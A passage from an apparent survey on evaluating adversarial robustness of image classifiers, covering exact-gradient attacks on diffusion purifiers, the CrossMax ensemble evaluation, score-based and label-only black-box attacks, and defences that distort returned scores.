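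Computing those gradients takes a great deal of memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports up to 25 GB for just five steps of a 2 GB model. Researchers have therefore used several approximations:

- BPDA skips the purifier's derivative. According to Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, most earlier defences treated it as the strongest available attack.
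- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. It is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- The surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps and differentiates through those.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The forward pass saves only the image $x_t$ and the random noise $z_t$ at each step. The backward pass then recomputes one denoising step $D$ at a time and applies the chain rule:

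$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The graphics processor never holds more than one step's intermediate results, but the running time roughly doubles. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used this method to compare attacks on DiffPure. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with predictions from a single purification and from an average of 50. The adjoint figure comes from DiffPure's own evaluation, and the others come from the same 510 test images.

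| Attack | 1 purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | Not reported |
| DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Exact gradient | 45.69% | 42.75% |

All of these attacks averaged over random draws (20 per step in those Du and colleagues ran themselves), so randomness doesn't explain the gap between BPDA and the exact gradient. BPDA had been enough to break PixelDefend. It probably fails against DiffPure because DiffPure redraws much of the image, so the classifier's gradient at the purified image is a poor substitute for the gradient at the input.

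*DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack that adds a loss on the intermediate images to the usual classification loss. It reported an accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure, well below the figures in the table. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to how it counted successes. If an attack stops as soon as one random purification produces an error, the image is counted as a success even though the next purification might lead to a correct classification. Du and colleagues instead saved the final images and classified them again with fresh noise.

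They also attacked a purifier that runs 1,500 steps of noisy gradient descent on a learned energy function. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. On a version with smooth activation functions, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the attack with the exact gradient, both averaged over 50 purifications. They did not run the exact attack on the original, non-smooth version.

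Evaluations of newer purifiers still rely on approximations. *NADD* (2026) uses the surrogate process with 20 draws per step, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports results under BPDA with and without EOT. Given the gap in the table, accuracy under BPDA alone is weak evidence that a purifier of this kind is robust.

### Errors in the attack code

Checkpointing is exact only if the second computation of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues found errors in every implementation they examined. A widely used library for solving such equations rounds the time values it passes to the denoiser. If the attack's code doesn't round them the same way, the backward pass differentiates the denoiser at slightly different times. Some code also fails to reuse the noise, which matters for defences whose later steps depend on it. Other attacks used few draws because they ran purifications one after another.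 Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel, with up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.

The most serious omission concerns guided purifiers, which compare the image under construction $u$ with the original input $x$ and adjust it to stay similar:

$$u_{i+1} = u_i - \eta \, \nabla_u G(u_i, x).$$

The input affects $u_{i+1}$ through $\nabla_u G$, so the attacker needs a second derivative, $\nabla_x \nabla_u G$. By default, differentiation software treats $\nabla_u G$ as a constant and omits this term. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only in $G$, so the software returns a gradient of exactly zero even though the output depends on the input. *TARO* (2026) makes the same point about purifiers that run an optimisation, and distinguishes this error from masking by randomness. More EOT draws can't correct the error, because the term is missing from every draw.

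### One purification or many

With correct gradients and several purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues report that robust accuracy drops below 17.19%. This doesn't contradict the 42.75% that Du and colleagues found, because the two evaluations define success differently. Du and colleagues average the outputs of 50 purifications and count an image as broken if the average is wrong. Kassis and colleagues count it as broken if any one of several purifications leads to an error, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had proposed for attackers who can submit an image repeatedly. If an adversarial image fools a fraction $p$ of purifications, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability

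$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Counting any error as a successful attack is reasonable for a spam filter that lets senders retry without limit, but it also counts mistakes that the purifier makes without an attacker. If random purification causes an unaltered image to be misclassified 5% of the time, ten runs produce at least one error 40% of the time.

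*Keep It Real* (2025) encountered this problem with a nine-step diffusion purifier, which was short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The purifier's worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD, but some images that the model usually classified correctly also counted as failures by chance. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs.

Taking a majority vote over several purifications can make a defence less vulnerable to repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues found that voting preserved some robustness to norm-bounded attacks. They also designed perturbations that vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, and reported that these reduced accuracy to near 0% even with voting. They contrast these perturbations with norm-bounded ones, so this result doesn't establish the defence's accuracy at ε = 8/255.

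Researchers also disagree about whether EOT is the right attack for purifiers. If the gradient favours brightening a pixel in half the random draws and darkening it in the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, though either change would fool some draws. Wang, Fu and their co-authors therefore designed DiffHammer to concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reply that DiffHammer's code computed gradients incorrectly, and that the special strategies of both DiffHammer and DiffAttack made them weaker than standard attacks with correct gradients.

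### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines randomness with an unusual voting rule called CrossMax. The defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies, adds more noise and gives the stack to a single network. Linear classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, which CrossMax combines. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also showed that an unlimited attack towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which often happens with robust models.

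CrossMax is meant to prevent any single layer from dominating the vote. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the logit that layer $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's largest logit,

$$a_{i,c} = z_{i,c} - \max_j z_{i,j},$$

then subtracts the largest $a_{i,c}$ for each class across the layers, and returns the third-highest result for each class. Suppose four layers give cat values of 0, −0.1, −0.4 and −2 after the first subtraction. The output for cat is −0.4. Lowering the second layer's value by 0.2 has no effect on it, but lowering it by 1 changes the output to −1.1. The gradient reflects only tiny changes, so it is zero for the second and fourth layers. As the attack proceeds, the layers that determine the output can change, and the gradient then jumps.

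Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes and many local minima. Holding the defence's random choices constant made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. The original attack found only 60% of adversarial examples known to exist. They built a stronger attack in stages and tested it on 100 images from each dataset at ε = 8/255. The models came from the designers' released code and are less accurate than the larger, unreleased models in the designers' paper.

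| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, which made the model easy to attack. Adversarial examples computed on this copy also fooled the full defence, more often than examples computed on the full defence directly. This transfer is evidence against the explanation that the copy was weak because CrossMax had been the source of the robustness, which the copy's weakness alone could have meant. The copy used the defence's own weights, so this was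 a white-box attack that avoided one masking component.

EOT then lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The final stage used up to 100 draws per step and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. A separate attack based on AutoAttack's APGD also used the copy without CrossMax and lowered accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10. Taking the better of the two attacks for each image lowered it to 10.9%. The cat-like features were not good evidence of robustness, because a model can have interpretable gradients and still misclassify images after small perturbations.

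The first version of this evaluation had a serious bug. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After $k$ stages, the perturbation could therefore be as large as $k \times 8/255$. Some perturbations were ten times the permitted size, nearly a third of the pixel range. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and their claims about the defence. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

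Robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget. The corrected code therefore saves the final images, and a separate script checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

### A differentiable front end

A defence can mask gradients even if it has no obviously suspicious component like CrossMax. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds its input directly to its output and normally helps gradients pass. They kept the classifier fixed and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

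They also built randomised ensembles that pick one of three models for each query. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from differences in the model's scores, and Square Attack changes random patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
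| Single | 0% | 1% | 3% | Not run |
| Single with front end | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 2% | 76% | 66% | Not run |
| Ensemble with front end | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end stopped PGD but had almost no effect on the black-box attacks. Random selection did the opposite, because black-box attacks compare the scores of two queries and the ensemble may use a different model for each, so the difference partly reflects the change of model. Combining the two made both kinds of attack look weak against a model with almost no robustness. BPDA still worked because the front end changes images very little, so the attacker could ignore it and use the classifier's gradient.

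PGD broke the ensemble without front ends even though it didn't average over draws. Boytsov and colleagues explain that the three models shared an architecture, so adversarial examples for one also fooled the others. They tested this with ensembles of three adversarially trained models with different architectures. After training at ε = 2/255, the models averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked them separately, but the ensemble kept 64%. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. Averaging was necessary here because the models' gradients differed.

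AutoAttack can still fail if the randomised model also masks its gradients. When the software detects randomness, it prints a warning and recommends a version that includes EOT but omits Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues ran both that version and Square Attack on an ensemble with front ends and classifiers adversarially trained at ε = 2/255, and accuracy remained at 90.8%. Adversarial examples computed without the front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

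## Attacks that use the model's scores

An attacker who can query a model and read its scores can estimate derivatives without backpropagation. For coordinate $i$, the central difference is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \mu e_i) - L(x - \mu e_i)}{2\mu},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and the probe size μ is how far the attacker moves the coordinate each way. Each coordinate takes two queries, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates takes 6,144, and twenty steps of PGD would take 122,880. A single gradient for a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture takes over half a million.

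Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues' *ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth-order optimisation, avoids computing full gradients. It picks a few coordinates at random, estimates their derivatives and updates those coordinates before moving on to others. It also searches for a low-resolution perturbation first, enlarges it to the size of the image, and raises the resolution in stages. Within each stage, it samples the pixels that seem most important more often.

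### Random directions

The attacker can also move every coordinate at once in a random direction $v$. If the loss is locally linear with gradient $g$, the difference quotient along $v$ equals $g \cdot v$. Multiplying it by $v$ gives, for coordinate $k$,

$$(g \cdot v)\, v_k = g_k v_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} g_j v_j v_k.$$

When the entries of $v$ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the first term is exactly $g_k$ and the others average to zero. Two queries therefore give an unbiased but very noisy estimate of all 3,072 derivatives.

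Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used this idea in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), which they replaced with *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws directions from a normal distribution. The 2018 paper also covers services that return only some of the scores, or only a ranked list of the top labels.

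SPSA uses directions made of +1s and −1s. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used, the attacker minimises the logit margin and repeats these steps:

1. Draw $n$ random sign vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$.
2. For each one, query the model at $x + \mu v_i$ and $x - \mu v_i$ and compute the margin at both points.
3. Divide the difference between the two margins by $2\mu$ and multiply by $v_i$, which gives one estimate of the gradient.
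4. Average the $n$ estimates and take a step against the average.
5. Project the image back into the budget.

The queried images may lie outside the budget, because only the final image has to stay within it. Uesato and colleagues chose sign vectors because the theory behind SPSA requires the reciprocals of the entries to have a finite average. Normally distributed entries don't meet this requirement, because they can be too close to zero. The team also tried NES and ZOO, and thought the choice between such methods was relatively unimportant.

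### The accuracy of the estimate

The cosine similarity between the estimate $\hat g$ and the true gradient $g$ measures how useful a step along $\hat g$ is. On a linear loss, a step along $\hat g$ changes the loss by that cosine times the change from a step of the same ℓ2 length along $g$.

With $n$ sign vectors in $d$ dimensions, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

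Its average inner product with $g$ is $\|g\|^2$. To find its average squared length, expand the square. Each of the $n$ terms that pair a vector with itself contributes $d\|g\|^2$, because every sign vector has squared length $d$. Each of the $n(n-1)$ terms that pair two different vectors contributes $\|g\|^2$ on average. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 \left(1 + \frac{d-1}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/n}}.$$

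| Directions | Queries | Cosine for $d$ = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.71 |

Coordinate-wise differences would have given the exact gradient of a linear loss, with a cosine of 1, using 6,144 queries. Random directions are useful because the attacker can instead use those queries to take 24 inaccurate steps of 256 queries each. If each step makes 0.20 times the progress of an exact step, together they make 4.8 times as much progress as one exact step, as long as the loss stays roughly linear and the budget leaves room for all the steps.

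PGD uses only the signs of the derivatives. With 128 directions, the estimated sign of a typical-sized derivative is correct only 58% of the time, but errors in successive steps partly cancel, as they do when an attacker averages over a randomised defence.

Attacks can succeed with even worse estimates. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran NES on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 30 samples per estimate, for which the formula gives a cosine of at most about 0.10. NES still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of images at ε = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (12.75 on 0-to-255), and the successful attacks took 347 queries on average.

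### Using what is known about gradients

*Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that a standard least-squares estimate, which covers the leading methods of the time, is in a certain sense optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But attackers usually know something about it, because the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the new one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives. The paper's attack, Bandit, uses both facts and improves success rates and query efficiency by a factor of two to six.

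The accuracy formula shows why it helps when neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Suppose the attacker changes a CIFAR-10 image only in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, with each colour shifted by a single amount within a block. The search then has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 dimensions, and 128 directions give a cosine of 0.63 with the part of the gradient that block-wise changes can express. The cosine with the whole gradient is 0.63 times that part's share of the gradient's length, which exceeds 0.20 if the part accounts for more than about 10% of the gradient's squared length. A gradient with no spatial pattern would have about 6% of its squared length in that part, so even a weak pattern makes blocks worthwhile.

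SignHunter, by Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, saves queries by searching directly for the signs of the derivatives, without estimating their sizes.

### The probe size

A very small probe measures the same slope that backpropagation would, so masking affects it too. If the gradient is zero because the score is flat around the image, the two queries return the same score. If the gradient points in a misleading direction, so does the estimate.

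A larger probe measures the average slope over a distance. In exact terms, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, show for normally distributed directions, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed loss,

$$L_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[L(x + \mu u)\right],$$

which averages the original loss over a cloud of nearby images. Smoothing removes small irregularities. A ripple in the loss that never exceeds a height $A$ adds at most $A/\mu$ to a central difference, however steep it is. But smoothing also removes real detail, so the estimate is biased as a measure of the local slope.

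In the earlier example with two pixel values, the loss was $0.3 + 0.2\,c(a) + 0.01\,b^2$, where $c(a)$ stopped rising after one unit. The error lay in the direction of $b$, but FGSM followed $a$. A one-sided difference, which compares the photograph with a single changed copy, gives these slopes:

| Probe size | Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

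With a probe size of 8, the attacker correctly prefers $b$, although its estimate of 0.025 for $a$ is far below the true slope at the photograph. A central difference would miss $b$ at any probe size because the loss is equally high on both sides of the photograph. Starting the attack from a random point would fix this.

An attacker also needs a larger probe when scores are rounded. Suppose a service returns probabilities to two decimal places. The cat photograph's true probability is 0.8409, and it rises by 0.0018 for each unit of the probe along some direction.

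| Probe size | Scores returned | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.86 and 0.83 | 0.0019 |

The small probes give a slope estimate of exactly zero, although the probability is changing. Repeating the queries would not help, since rounding gives the same answer every time. Rounding changes each score by at most 0.005, so it changes the estimated slope by at most 0.005/μ, a bound that shrinks as the probe size μ grows.

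### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with gradient estimates altogether. Their attack proposes a random change, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the loss improves. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start with vertical stripes that shift every colour value up or down by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε at random.
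3. Query the model. If the loss is better than the best so far, keep the new image and store its loss. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the model errs or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of the image, as in the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, they are about 7 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) attributes the choice of squares to the filters in convolutional networks, which process small patches of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter, the best earlier ℓ∞ attack.

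Andriushchenko and colleagues say that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack because it uses no local gradient information. This is true of masking that affects the slope at a point. With ε = 8, a colour value either stays the same or jumps by 16, such as from 92 to 108 or back. In the 3-bit defence, where the derivative is always zero, a jump of this size moves many pixels across a threshold. A sharply curved loss near the photograph doesn't matter either, because the search never evaluates images there. Boytsov and colleagues' front end stopped PGD but hardly affected Square Attack. Long computations slow each query but don't corrupt the comparison of scores.

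Other kinds of masking do affect the random-search attack. Saturated probabilities block it, along with other score-based attacks. A randomised model may return a better score by luck. The attack keeps that score as its best so far and then rejects real improvements, which helps to explain its failure against Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble. Random search also can't correct for a loss that rewards the wrong changes.

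### Noise and random scaling

Several defences exploit this weakness by adding a little noise to the input, to the features inside the network, or to the logits. The noise rarely changes the predicted label, because the leading class usually wins by a wide margin, but an attacker has to detect much smaller differences. Suppose the margins at two probes differ by 0.01, and each response contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured difference then has a standard error of 0.028, and the attacker must make each query 32 times to reduce that error to 0.005, half the true difference. A larger probe also helps, because it increases the difference the attacker has to detect.

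Random logit scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all logits by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the probabilities change:

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

The cat photograph's probability is 0.84 without scaling, 0.49 at $m$ = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at $m$ = 10. An attacker can't tell whether a lower score comes from a better perturbation or a smaller $m$.

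Dashtbani and colleagues compared these defences on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 12.75/255, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise (the stronger of two levels) | 3.4 points | 88.4% | 54.9% | 60.3% | 79.0% |
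| Feature noise | 0.6 points | 84.9% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 70.9% |
| Logit noise | 0.4 points | 87.4% | 51.1% | 43.1% | 66.2% |
| Scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 18.8% | 59.9% |
| Scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 43.1% |

NES was affected least, probably because it already averages many noisy estimates and never relies on a single stored score. Under the widest scaling, Square Attack's successful attacks used an average of only 92 of the 10,000 allowed queries. It apparently succeeded early or not at all, as one would expect if a score that is favorable by chance soon blocks further progress.

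The widest scaling hardly relies on randomness, because a uniform draw between 0.5 and 1,000 exceeds 10 about 99% of the time. At a scale of 10, the cat photograph's probabilities are already saturated, so anyone who reads them learns little more than the label. Honest users also lose information, because the classifier's calibration error (the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy) rises from 2.7% to 4.5%.

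Dashtbani and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which Square Attack averaged ten responses for each candidate image, over at most 1,000 candidates. Its success rate rose from 56.8% to 82.7% against the weaker input noise, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% against the widest scaling.

Averaging is a poor way to remove a factor that multiplies every logit, because the DLR loss is unaffected by such a factor and needs only one query per candidate. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this loss, but it should defeat their defence under their own threat model, in which the attacker receives the scaled logits. It would also work with probabilities, because their logarithms give the differences between logits, except where saturation has rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1.

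### Deterministic distortions of the loss

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, changes the logits without using randomness so that the margin follows a different curve. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 1 appears as 5, so an attacker who lowers the visible margin raises the true one. The attacker can respond by maximising the visible margin instead. A later version of AAA uses a sine-like curve that rises in some places and falls in others.

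Two teams broke the sine version with the same idea. After a certain number of failed attempts, the attacker switches from lowering the visible margin to raising it, and switches back when that also stalls. Dashtbani and colleagues used this method to raise Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, up from 115.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, the other team, designed a curve meant to resist such reversals. It also uses intervals of length τ. If $r$ is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, the visible margin lies above the bottom by one of two amounts:

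$$\text{upper branch: } h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{lower branch: } h\tau - h\,r.$$

The two branches alternate in narrow strips. On the upper one, a better adversarial image has a lower visible margin. On the lower one, it has a higher visible margin. With the default values τ = 6 and $h$ = 0.3, three nearby margins appear as follows:

| True margin | Branch | Visible margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | Lower | 0.810 |
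| 3.05 | Lower | 0.885 |
| 2.95 | Upper | 3.865 |

An attacker at 3.05 who minimises the visible margin would reject the improvement to 2.95 and accept the setback to 3.30.

Fu and colleagues prove that, against a random version of the defence, an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements almost never succeeds, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the true margin starts at τ or more and changes little at each step. If no step changed the margin by 0.5 or more and both branches were equally likely, the success rate would be at most 0.05%. But ordinary Square Attack fooled a WideResNet-50 protected by the deterministic version on 27.7% of images, so the assumptions evidently don't describe that attack well.

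The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives accuracy under four versions of Square Attack. Random acceptance keeps half of the apparently worse candidates, and simulated annealing keeps fewer as the attack proceeds.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
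| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversal | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Random acceptance | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest figure in each column as the defence's performance against an attacker who plays optimally. For Dashed Line, that figure is 60.9%, under simulated annealing. But simulated annealing is too weak to measure the defence, because it leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%, whereas the standard attack leaves it at 1.6%.

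A stronger attack uses the formulas to compute the true margin from a single query. It requires knowing τ and $h$, but not the positions of the strips. Within an interval, the lower branch only produces values up to $h\tau$ and the upper branch only produces values from $h\tau$ to τ, so the attacker can tell from the visible margin which branch produced it. For example, a visible margin of 0.885 is below 1.8, so it comes from the lower branch, and the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.885)/0.3 = 3.05$. A defender could try to keep τ and $h$ secret, but an attacker could probably estimate them by moving gradually between two images and recording where the visible margin jumps and how steeply it changes.

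Fu and colleagues identify a related weakness in the random version of their defence. An attacker can repeat a query until both branches have appeared, then minimise the larger value. They say this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but it takes three, because each query after the first has an even chance of showing the other branch. They recommend the deterministic version because of this weakness, although inverting the formulas works on both versions.

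### Gradient confusion

The gradient confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues uses the model's own gradients to choose which probabilities to return. If $f$ is the true margin between the top two probabilities and $\tilde f$ the visible one, the defence looks for an output that solves

$$\min \; \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5,$$

and keeps the predicted label the same. Ideally the inner product is negative, so that an attacker who follows the visible gradient moves the wrong way. An exact solution is impractical, so the defence approximates one. It adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

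The defence reduced the success rate of the ℓ∞ Square Attack, with up to 1,000 queries per image, from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The rate was 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with random scaling. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, the defence reduced the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%. The defence also changed the returned probabilities more than any of the other defences did. On ImageNet, the average ℓ1 distance was 0.58, above the stated limit of 0.5, presumably because the defence adjusts the output again after the optimisation.

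During Square Attack, the visible and true gradients differed by an average of 25° to 28° on ten CIFAR-10 images and 24.5° to 84.4° on ten ImageNet images. Following the visible gradient still leads towards an error when the angle is below 90°, so these measurements don't support the idea that the defence sends attackers the wrong way. At 28° the cosine is 0.88, far better than the 0.20 that SPSA gets from 256 queries.

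Random search is more sensitive to the angle, but not enough to stop it. A small random move changes the visible and true margins in opposite directions with probability equal to the angle divided by 180°, which is 16% at 28°. Yet Square Attack's successes on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence, so the search seems to have stalled almost at once. A single misleadingly low margin, stored as the best so far, would explain the stall better than a persistent error in direction.

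The adaptive tests are also weak. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% of images when it averaged ten responses per candidate and 30.1% when it reversed direction, compared with 33.8% when unmodified. Averaging can't help against a deterministic defence, which returns the same answer each time, and it leaves only 100 candidates within the 1,000-query limit. Javeri and colleagues report 30.1% as the worst case, even though the unmodified attack succeeded more often.

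### Unchanged decision boundaries

Random scaling, Dashed Line and gradient confusion all change a network's scores but keep its predicted labels, so every image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. Standard Square Attack reduced the undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy, and the images it found would also fool the Dashed Line version. The true robust accuracy of the Dashed Line version is therefore at most 1.6%, and the 72.3% measured with the same attack overstates it by at least 70.7 percentage points.

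Input noise differs slightly because it sometimes changes the predicted label. This reduces accuracy, but it could in principle also stop some adversarial examples from working reliably.

A company that hosts a model can still benefit from making queries less informative, because an attacker who needs thousands of queries instead of a hundred pays more and is easier to detect. But this protects only against attackers who depend on the returned scores. An attacker who has the weights can read the logits before the defence changes them, and others can transfer examples from another model or use only the returned labels.

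## Attacks that use only the predicted label

A predicted label is the coarsest output a classifier can return. The service that rounded probabilities to two decimal places still revealed a change of one percentage point, but a label changes only when another class overtakes the current one. If an attacker lowers the cat photograph's logit margin from 2 to 0.1, the label is still "cat", even though the image is now almost misclassified. The attacker can measure only a loss that is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the loss is flat except for a jump at the decision boundary. Finite differences around the original image are therefore zero unless the probe is long enough to cross the boundary, which leaves an attack such as SPSA without a direction to follow.

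### Finding the boundary

An attacker can get a signal back by starting from an image $x'$ that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise or a picture of a dog, and working back towards the original $x$. The first step is a binary search along the line between them,

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, x'.$$

The attacker queries the midpoint between the photograph and the dog picture. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary lies in the half nearer the photograph. Otherwise, it lies in the half nearer the dog picture. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to about one part in 1,000. If the two images are 20 apart in ℓ2 distance, the attacker now has a misclassified image within 0.02 of the boundary.

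At the decision boundary, the two largest logits are equal, so even a very small change to the input can determine which label the model returns. A query there shows whether the change raised or lowered the margin between the two logits, but not by how much.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on deep networks for ImageNet. Boundary Attack is a random walk along the boundary:

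1. Start from a misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, this is random noise. For a targeted one, it is a picture of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the distance from the original image stays the same.
3. If the model still errs, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still errs. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat until the steps towards the original shrink almost to zero.

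The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them.

On a CIFAR-10 network, Boundary Attack's median perturbation was a root-mean-square change of about 0.60 in the colour values, on the 0-to-255 scale. Among gradient-based attacks, the median was 0.61 for DeepFool (which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear), 0.70 for Carlini and Wagner's attack with its default settings, and 1.3 for FGSM. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than Boundary Attack's.

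On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image to reach these distances. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only needs a perturbation too small to notice can stop Boundary Attack much earlier.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. The attack used only the name each model returned. These models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most changed colour values by roughly 8 to 25, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

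### HopSkipJump

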